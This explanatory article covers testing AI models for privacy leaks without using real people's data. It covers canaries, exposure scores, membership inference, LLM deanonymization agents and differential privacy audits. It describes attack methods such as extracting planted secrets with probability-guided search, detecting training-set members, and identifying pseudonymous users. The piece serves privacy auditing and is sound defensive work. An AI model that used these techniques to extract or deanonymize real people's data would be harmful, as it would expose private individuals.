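# Testing AI systems for privacy leaks without using real people's data

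## Why a privacy test can itself expose people

A privacy test measures whether and how often an AI system gives out personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, and academic researchers run them on products already in use. To score the output, testers need to know the correct answer, which is usually a fact about someone's life.

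To test whether a chatbot reveals a private person's home address, a tester first has to find the address and keep it on file. The tester then sends a question containing the person's name to the company that runs the chatbot, which may keep it in its logs. Large tests often use a second model to mark the answers, which means sending that model the address along with the name. If the chatbot gets the address right, the tester now has a prompt that produces a stranger's address. Publishing that prompt lets other researchers check the finding, but it also lets anyone else get the address. Measuring a leakage rate with a useful margin of error takes hundreds or thousands of people, most of whom will never learn that they were part of the test.

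Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, ran into most of these problems. They built agents from large language models (LLMs, the kind of system behind chatbots) that search the web to work out who is behind a pseudonymous account. They did not publish the names they found, the matching code or the processed profiles, which protects the people concerned but prevents anyone outside the team from rerunning the study. One of their datasets, a set of interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had released in partly redacted form, had no answer key. The agent named 11 of the 33 scientists the team tried to identify. The researchers checked the names by hand and judged nine correct, but wrote that they could not fully verify the accuracy. Doing so would probably have required asking the scientists, and confirming a guess about an anonymous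 person completes the identification.

### Four behaviours and the answers they need

A chatbot that produces a correct address may have got there in several ways, and each calls for a different answer key.

A model that reveals personal information may have repeated its training data. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) points out that most research on the privacy of language models has concentrated on this behaviour, known as memorisation. To confirm it, a tester needs the original record and needs to know that the record was in the training data. Outsiders seldom know this, because developers rarely disclose what they trained on. Without that knowledge, a match between the record and the model's output proves little, since a model that completes a work email address correctly may only have guessed that the firm uses first name,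 dot, surname.

The model may instead have inferred the answer. A forum user who complains about a ferry timetable and the price of a student pass has hinted at a town and an age without stating either. Attribute inference works on text the model has never seen, so deleting someone from the training data does not prevent it. Testing for it requires a list of true facts about each author. Yukhymenko and colleagues use eight: age, sex, income level, location, birthplace, education, occupation and relationship status. A careful tester also wants a label for whether the text supports the inference, to separate reasoning from luck. According to Yukhymenko and colleagues, earlier teams that studied real posts each built such a dataset from scratch and then kept it private for legal and ethical reasons. Every new team therefore has to profile a new set of real people.

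A third behaviour involves facts that the system properly holds. An assistant with access to its user's mailbox may know that the user is having chemotherapy. Mentioning this to the hospital's booking desk is unremarkable, but mentioning it to a client who asks why a meeting has moved is a serious breach. The test's answer key therefore has to include judgements about who may learn each fact and for what purpose, and reasonable people will disagree about some cases. The test also needs private material for the assistant to hold, and the realistic kind is other people's mailboxes and medical notes.

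Lastly, the system may identify someone from an image. Testing for this requires a photograph and the real name of the person in it. A well-designed test includes private individuals as well as celebrities, because recognising a film star does little harm. It also has to control for other clues in the picture, since a model can use a name badge or a school crest without recognising the face.

### What the law permits

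European law covers most of these answer keys. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person is personal data. A file without names may still qualify if someone could be identified indirectly, by any means reasonably likely to be used. The regulation does not cover information that never related to an identifiable person, which is much of the legal appeal of inventing the data.

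Stricter rules cover special categories of data, including health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religious belief, sexual orientation and biometric data used to identify someone. Processing these is prohibited unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or scientific research under legal safeguards. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, reviews the case law. In a 2023 judgment involving Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that when someone collects mixed data in bulk and cannot separate the items, one sensitive item is enough to bring the whole set under the prohibition. A tester who collects a few thousand real forum comments will almost certainly collect at least one such item. Even if the comments are public, the exception for published data applies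 only if the person clearly intended to make the data available to everyone.

The same opinion gives developers a strong reason to test. In the Board's view, a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A developer who wants it treated as anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, has to show that for every person in the training data, the likelihood of someone extracting their data directly from the model and the likelihood of it appearing in response to queries are both insignificant. Authorities are to consider how widely and how well the developer has tested against attacks, including attribute inference and the regurgitation of training data. So to show that a model contains no personal data, the developer needs known facts about people to test it with.

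The EU AI Act, the bloc's main law on artificial intelligence, lets organisations process special categories of data to detect and correct bias, but only under tight conditions. Until this year, Article 10(5) gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced that paragraph with a new Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* gives 27 July 2026 as the date of entry into force. The processing must be strictly necessary, and synthetic or anonymised data must be inadequate for the purpose. No other party may have access to the data. The organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first, and must record why nothing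 else would work.

None of this authorises a leakage test as such. Article 4a might at most cover a test of whether a system leaks more about one ethnic group than another. Even then, the ban on access by other parties seems to rule out sending the records to an outside model provider.

A separate law, still under negotiation, would amend the GDPR itself. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they want to keep the present definition of personal data.

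### The substitutes

Researchers use several methods to avoid holding strangers' secrets. They plant artificial records, called canaries, in training data and check whether the model reproduces them. They invent people with consistent ages, jobs and home towns, and have language models write those people's posts. They replace the names and numbers in genuine documents with made-up ones, generate faces that belong to nobody, and fabricate identity cards and medical files. Some recruit volunteers who consent to the test. Others use real records but restrict them. Lermen and colleagues, for example, took accounts whose owners had publicly linked to a LinkedIn profile, removed the link and asked the system to recover it. However, "synthetic data" often means records sampled from a model trained on real people's records. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026) argue in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic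 Data Generation* that such records do not count as anonymous without further protection, because the model may have memorised individuals' records and may reproduce them.

### How testers score a leak

One of the most common tests is membership inference, in which the tester acts as an attacker and guesses from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. A crude version flags any record on which the model is unusually confident. The answer can itself be sensitive. If a clinic trained the model on its HIV patients' records, learning that someone's record was in the training data reveals that they have HIV.

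Suppose the tester has 1,000 records, of which half were in the training data, and the attack gives these results.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 60 | 440 | 500 |
| Not in the training data | 5 | 495 | 500 |

The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of members that the attack flags, 60 out of 500, or 12%. The false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags, 5 out of 500, or 1%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 60 out of 65, or about 92%. Overall accuracy is 55.5%, hardly better than tossing a coin. A tester who reported only accuracy would miss 60 people whom the attacker can pick out with some confidence.

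Precision also depends on the mix of records. If the same attack is run on the same model with 50,000 non-members instead of 500, the 1% error rate produces 500 false alarms, and precision drops to 60 out of 560, about 11%.

Real studies are sensitive to this too. In their main test on users of the forum Hacker News, Lermen and colleagues had 338 targets. The agent named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly and otherwise abstained, which gives 67% recall at 90% precision. Every one of those targets had an identity to find. For a harder case, matching two halves of the same Reddit user's history, the team worked out what happens when most targets have no match in the pool:

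precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

Here π is the share of targets who have a match, TPR is the true positive rate, FMR is the rate at which the attack gives a wrong name for targets who have a match, and FPIR is the rate at which it names somebody for targets who have no match. The researchers report that even when π is one in 10,000, the attack still has a recall of at least 9% at 90% precision.

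The attack may well be as good as the team reports, but a test of this size cannot establish that figure. By the formula, it requires an FPIR of about one in a million. The team ran 5,000 targets without a match, so the estimate must rest on having seen no false names at that setting. Zero in 5,000 is compatible with a true rate of about three in 5,000, at which precision would be under 2%.

### What a substitute might predict

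An artificial test should at least rank systems in the same order as a test on real data, a property called rank agreement. If system A leaks 30% of invented people's attributes and system B leaks 15%, while the rates for real people are 10% and 5%, the test overstates the leaks threefold but still correctly ranks B as safer. Rank agreement can hold even when the invented data is much too easy or much too hard, as long as the distortion affects all the systems in roughly the same way. Checking it requires running several systems on both kinds of data. Yukhymenko and colleagues did this with 18 language models and report that their invented Reddit users led to the same conclusions as real ones. Rank agreement can still fail when a distortion favours one system. For example, a model that wrote the invented posts might be better at interpreting them than its competitors are.

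Level agreement means that artificial and real data leak at the same rate. A developer needs it to tell a regulator how many people a leak is likely to affect. Every difference in difficulty between the two kinds of data matters here, including those that cancel out in a ranking. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) note in *Position*, citing earlier work, that canaries written to resemble the rest of the training data leak far more often than random strings. The tester's choice of canary therefore partly determines the measured leakage rate.

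Even a test on genuine records can misestimate the level of risk. Lermen and colleagues concede that people who once linked their accounts in public are probably easier to identify than people who never did, so their measured recall may be too high. They expect the false positive rate to hold for average profiles, because a well-calibrated attacker should not guess wrong more often on them. That is plausible, but it assumes that the attacker stays well calibrated on people who hide better, and nobody can check this without knowing who those people are.

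Showing that a system has no serious leak is the hardest task of all. One successful attack proves that a leak exists, but a failed attack doesn't rule out leaks that other attacks might find. The EDPB likewise tells regulators that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance to only those attacks.

If a tester plants 1,000 canaries and recovers none, the true leakage rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. For a model trained on a million people's records, that could mean 3,000 people exposed, even assuming that real records leak at the same rate as canaries. Those people would not be a random sample. Zhao and colleagues argue that generative models expose rare and minority records more than common ones. They also argue that searching the output for planted secrets can miss traces of training data that a more sophisticated attack would find. An average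 over typical artificial people is therefore a poor guide to the risk for the only patient in a region with an unusual disease, whom the Board's standard also covers.

A mathematical guarantee such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can change a computation's output, covers unusual records and attacks that nobody has invented yet. But a developer has to build it into the training, and it doesn't stop a model from inferring a stranger's home town from a complaint about a local ferry.

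## Planted secrets and the measurement of memorisation

Real secrets are scattered through a model's training data, and usually nobody has a list of them. To test whether the model repeats secrets, a developer can plant made-up ones, called canaries, in the training data and look for those in the model's output. The developer knows how often each canary appeared in training because they planted it.

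The method comes from *The Secret Sharer* by Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2019. Their language models were tiny by today's standards. One had about 600,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from five megabytes of financial news. The team added one sentence containing a social security number to the data, trained the model, and then typed in the sentence up to the number's third digit. The model filled in the other six digits correctly, even though it was too small to have memorised the whole dataset.

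### The experiment step by step

A typical canary test now runs as follows:

1. The tester picks a format with a blank in it, such as "The random number is …", and fills the blank at random to make perhaps 1,000 canaries.
2. A coin toss for each canary decides whether it goes into the training data. About half go in, and the rest stay out as controls.
3. The tester may add each planted canary several times, since repetition makes memorisation more likely and easier to measure.
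4. The developer trains the model with the settings intended for the real one. Carlini and colleagues found that two models of nearly equal accuracy could differ greatly in how much they memorised, depending on those settings.
5. The tester tries to get the canaries back. An extraction test supplies the start of a canary and checks whether the model produces the rest. A detection test runs membership inference on the canaries, flagging those that the model finds most probable.

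The controls show how much of the result is luck. Suppose the model correctly completes 40 of 500 planted canaries. If it also completes 35 of the 500 controls, which were not in its training data, it probably guessed most of the 40. Because a coin flip determined which canaries were planted, the two groups differ only by chance and by the effect of training.

Carlini and colleagues compared each planted canary with other ways of filling the same blank. Later studies instead split their canaries at random, which also gives a false positive rate from which auditors can derive statistical bounds on leakage.

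### Exposure

The probability that a model gives to a canary is hard to interpret by itself. Any decent model of English will find "Mary had a little lamb" more probable than "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. Carlini and colleagues therefore ranked the planted canary against all the other candidates in the same format, from most to least probable, and turned the rank into a score called exposure:

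exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) planted four-digit codes at OpenAI for *Unmasking the Secret Code*. A four-digit code has 10,000 candidates, and log₂(10,000) is 13.288. If the planted code ranks first, its exposure is 13.288 − log₂(1), or 13.29 bits. If it ranks 100th, its exposure is 13.288 − log₂(100), or 6.64 bits.

| Rank among 10,000 codes | Exposure (bits) |
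|---|---|
| 1 | 13.29 |
| 2 | 12.29 |
| 100 | 6.64 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0 |

The exposure score measures how much guesswork the model saves an attacker. An attacker guessing codes at random needs about 5,000 attempts on average, but one who tries them in the order the model ranks them needs 100 if the planted code ranks 100th. Each further bit of exposure halves that number.

A model that has memorised nothing still gives exposure scores above zero, because a canary could land anywhere in the ranking. The median exposure is then 1 bit. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (Jagielski, 2023) calculates a mean of about 1.44, which is higher because a few canaries rank near the top by chance. A quarter of unmemorised canaries will score 2 bits or more, so a single canary at 2 bits is no sign of a leak.

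Jagielski also connects exposure to the error rates of membership inference. Suppose the median planted canary has an exposure of 6.64 bits, and an attacker flags everything the model assigns a higher probability than that canary. The attacker would then catch half of the planted canaries and wrongly flag about 1% of the controls.

Scores from tests with different numbers of candidates are not comparable. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026), a study of small models for computer security teams, ranks each planted network address or device name against 100 valid variants. Its highest possible score is 6.66 bits, which means the planted item ranked first. In the four-digit test, almost the same score means 99 wrong codes ranked above the right one.

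When there are too many candidates to rank them all, testers can score a random sample, but this limits the result. With 1,000 alternatives, no canary can score much above 10 bits. Testers can instead fit a skewed bell curve to the sampled scores and estimate how many candidates would score better than the canary. This estimate has no ceiling, so it can distinguish a canary that barely comes first from one that is far ahead.

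### Why a top-ranked secret may never appear

Exposure compares the planted secret only with other ways of filling the same blank. The model's output depends on the actual probabilities and on how it picks each piece of text.

Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next digit, can miss the most probable code. For a two-digit code, a model might give 0 a 30% chance of being the first digit and then treat all ten second digits as equally likely, so each code beginning with 0 has a 3% chance. It might give 2 a 20% chance of being the first digit and, after a 2, give 8 a 90% chance, so 28 has an 18% chance. If the other first digits share the remaining 50% evenly, 28 is the most probable code, but greedy decoding starts with 0 and never produces it.

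Carlini and colleagues saw this happen when they planted the number 281265017. It ranked first among a billion candidates, but the most likely digit to follow "The random number is" was 0. The probabilities can also be much lower than in the two-digit example. A four-digit code with a probability of 2 in 10,000 ranks first, with the maximum exposure of 13.29 bits, if every other code has a probability of slightly less than 1 in 10,000. In ordinary use, the model would be unlikely to produce any code unless someone first typed the right opening words.

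For these reasons, Schwarzschild and colleagues measure recovery separately from exposure. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) does the same, counting a secret as extractable only if some opening of a given length makes the model produce it in full under greedy decoding.

An attacker can do better than greedy decoding, though. Carlini and colleagues treated the possible numbers as a tree in which less probable digits had longer branches, and searched for the shortest path to a complete number. For a nine-digit canary, this took about 100,000 queries instead of a billion. The search always recovered the canary when its estimated exposure was above 33 bits and never when it was below 31. The true maximum for nine digits is 29.9 bits, so the canary had to be more probable than the other candidates by some margin. The attack also needs the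 model's probabilities, which a chatbot that returns only text does not supply.

### What the first tests found

Carlini and colleagues used canaries to test Smart Compose, the Google feature that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. Its model had learned from the messages of millions of users. The team planted phrases of five or seven random words, between one and 10,000 times each, in training data of over a billion word sequences. The model showed no measurable memorisation of the rarest phrases. At 10,000 insertions, exposure reached 10 bits, meaning that only about one in a thousand alternative phrases ranked as high. The paper describes such a phrase as 1,000 times more likely to come out than a random one, but that can't be inferred from its rank. Extracting the phrases was still far from possible, and the team established this without searching real emails for secrets.

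The small models leaked much more. Differentially private training prevented extraction, while standard remedies for overfitting, the tendency of a model to fit its training examples at the expense of new ones, did not. It cut the estimated exposure of a planted number from 31 bits to below 4, even at settings too weak to give a meaningful mathematical guarantee. However, each of those models contained only one canary, so a low score is little evidence of what else they might have memorised.

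The team also tested real secrets, using emails from the energy company Enron that a US regulator had made public. They trained a separate model on the messages of each employee who had sent a credit card or social security number. They list ten of these numbers, with exposures from 10 to 52 bits, and extracted three of them. This shows that models can also memorise secrets that nobody planted. But the team did not plant matching canaries in the same models, so the results can't be used to compare how often real and planted secrets leak. The test also required finding real people's card numbers in their emails, which canaries are meant to avoid.

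Researchers have since used exposure beyond text. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) applies it to models that predict people's movements and credits it with influencing audits of commercial systems and the adoption of privacy tools.

### What testers plant

The simplest canary is a random string. *ContextLeak* (2025), which tests for leaks from examples placed in a model's prompt rather than its training data, includes a 64-character string that begins f5b165224a58. Another of its canaries consists of 16 rare word fragments, starting "mpath migrantscter inconsistentcheon". A model is very unlikely to produce either by chance, so one verbatim copy in the output is strong evidence of a leak. Random strings resemble passwords and access keys, but not medical notes or complaints to a landlord.

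*ContextLeak* also uses false statements as canaries, such as "The sun rises in the west." These read naturally but are harder to score, because a model might produce one without having seen it, and there is no obvious list of equally likely alternatives.

Testers who want something closer to personal data can fill in a template with made-up names, addresses and phone numbers from Faker, a free software library. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the team's tests at Google, in which Kim Wells, aged 55, of 801 Leach Isle, Alexismouth, has a law degree and works as a clinical embryologist. The odd combination does no harm in a memorisation test, and may help by making the record hard to guess. A model that sees the same template hundreds of times learns its fixed wording, so the tester should score only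 the details that vary.

For *PANORAMA*, Selvam and Ghosh (2025) invented 9,674 people, using Faker for names and other details, and had a language model write each person's forum posts, reviews and marketplace listings. They then trained a model on subsets of this text, repeated 1, 5, 10 or 25 times, and asked it to continue passages from their openings. The more often a passage had appeared, the more closely the continuations matched the original. The rate of memorisation also varied between kinds of content, which a test with one fixed template cannot show.

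A third design repeats a pair of rare words. The tester picks two words that each occur exactly once in the training data and never side by side. With "ferrule" and "quokka", the canary would read "ferrule quokka ferrule quokka" and so on. Mitchell and colleagues, who took the idea from earlier work, repeat the pair 30 times. The model can learn the pair from almost nothing else in the data, so any rise in the pair's probability suggests that the model learned it from the canary. The design works only for detection, since anyone shown the first half of the canary can complete it.

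Optimised canaries are the most elaborate. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025) use small pictures as canaries. They train a model on data that includes a random half of the canaries, calculate how changing each pixel would have affected the finished model, adjust the pixels and repeat. They want the model to fit each picture well if it was in the training data and badly if it was not. In some settings these pictures revealed more than twice as much leakage as randomly chosen or deliberately mislabelled ones, although the advantage became unreliable under the strictest privacy protection.

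One difficulty is that canaries interfere with each other. If two are alike, training on one changes the model's response to the other, which makes it harder to tell which of them went in. Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, choose and adjust pictures so that each strongly affects its own score and barely affects the others. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, they compared how many planted canaries an attacker could detect while wrongly flagging 5% of the controls:

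| Canaries | Planted canaries detected | Time to craft |
|---|---|---|
| Dagréou and colleagues' | 31% | 1.2 hours |
| Mislabelled pictures | 22% | not reported |
| Boglioni and colleagues' | 15% | 96–120 hours |
| Random pictures | 5% | not reported |

Random pictures did no better than chance, so an audit that relied on them would have found nothing. But optimisation is not always worth the extra computation. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more categories, the new canaries reached 35%, while mislabelled pictures, which take no special computation to make, reached 33%.

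### When only the generated text is released

All these designs are meant to make a canary easy to find in the model. But some organisations never release the model. They train it on private text, use it to generate similar text, and publish only the generated text. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual canaries still work when the attacker sees only the published text.

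The researchers trained Mistral-7B, an open language model, on either 43,296 excerpts from film reviews or 120,000 news articles. They added a random half of 1,000 canaries to each dataset, repeating each one 12 times in the main test. The model then wrote as many new reviews or articles as the original dataset contained. The attacker counted which words followed which in the generated text and used the counts to estimate how probable each canary was. For comparison, the attacker did the same with text from four reference models whose canaries were known.

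The team reports the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the attack scores a randomly chosen planted canary higher than a randomly chosen control. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the table, "unusual" canaries are machine-written text with improbable wording, and "ordinary" ones are real reviews or articles held back from the dataset.

| Dataset | Canaries | AUC with access to the model | AUC from generated text only |
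|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Unusual | 0.999 | 0.620 |
| Film reviews | Ordinary | 0.911 | 0.741 |
| News | Unusual | 0.996 | 0.654 |
| News | Ordinary | 0.993 | 0.676 |

(The paper's introduction gives slightly lower best figures for generated text, 0.71 and 0.66.)

An attacker with access to the model detects unusual canaries more easily than ordinary ones, while an attacker with only the generated text detects ordinary ones more easily. The difference is largest among the attacker's most confident guesses. At a false positive rate of 1%, an attacker with the model detects 97% of the unusual film-review canaries, and an attacker with only the text detects 4%.

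When a prompt asks for a positive film review, the model begins with words that often begin film reviews, and each word makes some continuations likelier than others. This process almost never produces a canary made of strange words. The generated reviews therefore carry hardly any trace of the canary, even though the model has memorised it and anyone who can query the model's probabilities will find it. As the team made canaries stranger, detection from the text at first improved and then fell to chance, while detection from the model kept improving.

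An audit that planted random strings and searched the published text for them could therefore find nothing while ordinary-looking records were leaking. Meeus and colleagues estimate that a standard canary would have to appear 8 to 16 times more often in the training data to be as detectable from the published text as from the model.

The proposed remedy is a canary with an ordinary opening and an unusual ending. A fake film review, for example, might begin "A warm and often funny film about" and continue "parliament spoons lending violet arithmetic". The opening resembles text that the model does generate, and the ending gives the model something distinctive to memorise. The team took the openings from genuine records and had the model write the endings, keeping the canary's overall improbability constant.

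For film reviews, the AUC rose from 0.673 with no ordinary opening to 0.760 with a 30-word opening, compared with 0.741 for wholly ordinary canaries. For news, a 20-word opening did best, at 0.716, compared with 0.692 for no opening and 0.676 for wholly ordinary text. A 10-word opening did worse than all of these, at 0.646. At a false positive rate of 1%, the mixed design did not come first on either dataset, but these figures are noisy because 1% of about 500 controls is only about five false alarms. The explanation for why strange canaries fail is well supported, but the mixed design is only modestly better than ordinary text.

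Hardly any of the leakage was copying. A 50-word canary contains 49 pairs of neighbouring words. On average, 29.6 different pairs appeared in the generated reviews when the canary had been in the training data, and 28.0 when it had not. Eight-word sequences from the canary almost never appeared in either case, so someone reading the generated text for planted secrets would have seen nothing wrong.

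### Why planting exposes nobody

A tester can read a canary, send it to another company's model for marking and print it in a paper, because the secret in it belongs to no one. Even the exact prompt that extracts Kim Wells's phone number is safe to publish. Testers can also safely add extra copies of a canary to see how repetition affects leakage. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, doing this with a real record would increase the risk to the person it describes.

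This holds only if the canary is entirely artificial. The mixed canaries in *The Canary's Echo* begin with text from the dataset under test, and Dagréou and colleagues build theirs from pictures in the training set. This does no harm when the data are public film reviews and photographs, but canaries made this way from patient records would themselves contain personal data. Mitchell and colleagues avoid this problem by having a language model write canaries from only a description of the data's format.

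Another risk is that a randomly generated phone number may belong to a real person. Some of the network addresses in the study for computer security teams come from blocks reserved for documentation, so they cannot belong to anyone. Similarly, testers who plant phone numbers can use those that some countries set aside for fiction.

Planting canaries can make a model's output less useful. Meeus and colleagues added 6,000 canary records to the film reviews and then trained a classifier on the text that the model generated. The classifier's accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell from 91.5% to 89.3%. A developer can avoid this by training a second copy of the model just for the test, but that requires another training run. Outside researchers can neither plant canaries in a finished commercial model nor train a second copy that contains them, because canaries have to be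 in the data before training starts.

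## Auditing differential privacy with planted records

Developers can also use canaries to check the guarantee that comes with differential privacy. Training with this method is backed by a mathematical proof that no single record can affect the finished model by more than a stated amount. If an attack detects a planted record more reliably than that amount allows, the guarantee is false because of a mistake in either the proof or the code.

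### What the guarantee limits

Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains an extra record. Training involves random choices, so either dataset could produce many different models. Write M(D) for the model that comes out of training on D. The training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible models,

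Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

This means that adding or removing one record can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely, plus a small allowance δ, which many studies set at one in 100,000. When δ is zero, researchers call the guarantee pure differential privacy.

A smaller ε means stronger protection. Suppose an attacker thinks it equally likely that a certain record was or wasn't in the training data, and then sees the model. Under pure differential privacy, the attacker's chance of guessing correctly is at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

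| ε | e^ε | Highest possible chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 1.23 | 55.2% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88.1% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 98.2% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

A guarantee of ε = 8 rules out very little by itself. Known attacks are usually much less successful than it permits, which is one reason to measure leakage as well as prove a limit on it.

The strength of the guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If it covers single emails, someone with 50 emails in the data gets far weaker protection, because removing each email can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e^ε, or e^(50ε) for all 50. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) audits a stricter, user-level guarantee, under which the two datasets differ by everything that one user contributed. Similarly, an auditor who plants 12 copies of a canary has changed 12 records, and can't compare the result directly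 with a guarantee that covers a single record.

### How DP-SGD works

In ordinary training, the computer takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient for each, which is a list of small changes to the model's parameters that would make it fit that example better. It then applies the average of these changes and moves on to the next batch. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), the standard private method, works like this:

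1. Choose the batch at random, giving every example the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Calculate each example's gradient separately.
3. Clip the gradients. Any gradient longer than a limit c shrinks to length c and keeps its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random noise from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) to every parameter's total. The noise has a standard deviation of σ·c, where the developer chooses σ.
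5. Update the model and repeat.

Clipping limits how much one record can change the model at each step, and the noise hides the effect that remains. With c = 1, clipping shrinks an unusual record's gradient from length 40 to length 1, the most any record can contribute. Without clipping, a record's effect could be any size, so no fixed amount of noise would be sure to hide it. Random batches also help, because any given record is absent from most steps.

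Each training step leaks a little, and a proof adds up the leakage over thousands of steps to give the final ε, which is an upper limit. The standard proof assumes an attacker who sees every intermediate version of the model, so ε may overstate what someone could learn from the finished model alone.

### Turning an attack into a number

The classic audit trains many models with a canary in the data and many without it, and runs an attack that guesses which are which. Let S be the set of models for which the attack reports that the canary was there. Then Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is the attack's true positive rate (TPR), and Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] is its false positive rate (FPR). Putting these into the definition gives

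TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

and rearranging gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose the attack detects the canary in 60% of the models trained on it and raises a false alarm for 5% of the others. With δ near zero, ε must be at least ln(0.60/0.05) = ln(12), or about 2.48. If a developer had promised ε = 2, the attack should have detected the canary in at most 37% of the models trained on it at the same false alarm rate.

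*Canaries in the Bank* applies the same reasoning to reports that the canary was absent. In this example, these reports are correct for 95% of the models without the canary and wrong for 40% of the models with it, so ε ≥ ln(0.95/0.40), or about 0.86. The auditor keeps the larger of the two bounds.

However, the 60% and 5% are estimates from a limited number of models. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Debugging Differential Privacy* that an attack with one correct detection and no false alarms would seem to prove that ε is infinite, but two more trials could overturn that result. Auditors therefore use the lowest plausible TPR and the highest plausible FPR. The table shows the bound at 95% confidence, using exact (Clopper–Pearson) intervals and ignoring δ. The last column is for an attack that never makes a mistake.

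| Models trained with the canary, and as many without | Bound on ε from 60% TPR, 5% FPR | Bound on ε from a perfect attack |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.37 | 1.60 |
| 100 | 1.48 | 3.28 |
| 1,000 | 2.16 | 5.60 |
| 10,000 | 2.38 | 7.90 |

Even if a system printed its entire training set, an audit with 2,000 models could not show that ε was above 5.6. Refuting a claim of ε = 8 this way would take more than 20,000 models.

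### A claim of 0.21 and an audit of 2.79

Tramèr and colleagues audited Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD that clips inside each layer of the network. Its developers had published code that trained a model to recognize handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy, and claimed an ε of 0.21 and a δ of 10⁻⁵.

The canary was a picture of a digit with the wrong label and a checkerboard pattern in one corner. The team trained 100,000 models on the standard 60,000 digits and another 100,000 on the same digits plus the canary. The attack flagged a model as trained on the canary if the model's error on it fell below a threshold. It flagged 4,922 of the models that had trained on the canary and 174 of those that hadn't.

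If the claim had been true, an attack with 174 false alarms should have made at most about 216 correct detections. Even with confidence limits wide enough to keep the chance of error below one in ten billion, ε had to be above 2.79. Measuring only overall accuracy would have missed the problem, because the attack classified only 52% of the models correctly, below the 55% that a true ε of 0.21 allows.

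The cause was that the code underestimated each example's maximum influence by a factor of the batch size, 4,096, which made the noise 4,096 times too weak. The developers accepted the finding and began fixing the code. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the correct amount of noise makes the model considerably less useful, so the bug had also made the method look better than it was.

The team knew of two earlier systems with very similar mistakes. They calculated that 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claimed ε with 99% confidence. Small models are quick to check, but larger systems are harder. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) argues that auditors who see only inputs and outputs struggle with modern differentially private software, which chains together many components. It proposes a "grey-box" audit that developers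 could use to find privacy bugs while they write the code.

### Many canaries, one training run

Training a large language model 2,000 times to check its privacy is impractical. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes an audit that needs only one run. The auditor prepares many canaries and plants about half of them, chosen by coin toss, as in the tests described earlier. After training, the auditor ranks all the canaries by how well the model fits them, guesses that those at the top were included and those at the bottom were not, and may abstain on the rest.

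Suppose training satisfies pure ε-differential privacy. Then training with a given canary is at most e^ε times as likely to produce any particular model as training without it, and vice versa. Each coin had a 50% chance of coming up heads, so by Bayes' rule each guess has at most an e^ε/(1 + e^ε) chance of being right, even if the auditor already knows how all the other coins landed. The auditor can therefore do no better than someone whose guesses are each right independently with that probability, and whose number of correct guesses follows a binomial distribution.

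Suppose the auditor makes 100 guesses and gets 80 right. Setting e^ε/(1 + e^ε) = 0.8 gives e^ε = 4, so ε is about 1.39. But an auditor with only a 72.3% chance of guessing right each time would still get 80 or more about one time in 20. At 95% confidence, the audit therefore shows only that ε is at least 0.96. With 800 correct guesses out of 1,000, the bound rises to 1.25.

Steinke and colleagues tried this on a network that classifies the small photographs in CIFAR-10, using 5,000 canaries. For theoretical limits on ε of 1, 2, 4 and 8, they obtained lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. At ε = 8, the canaries reduced the network's accuracy from 78% to 76%.

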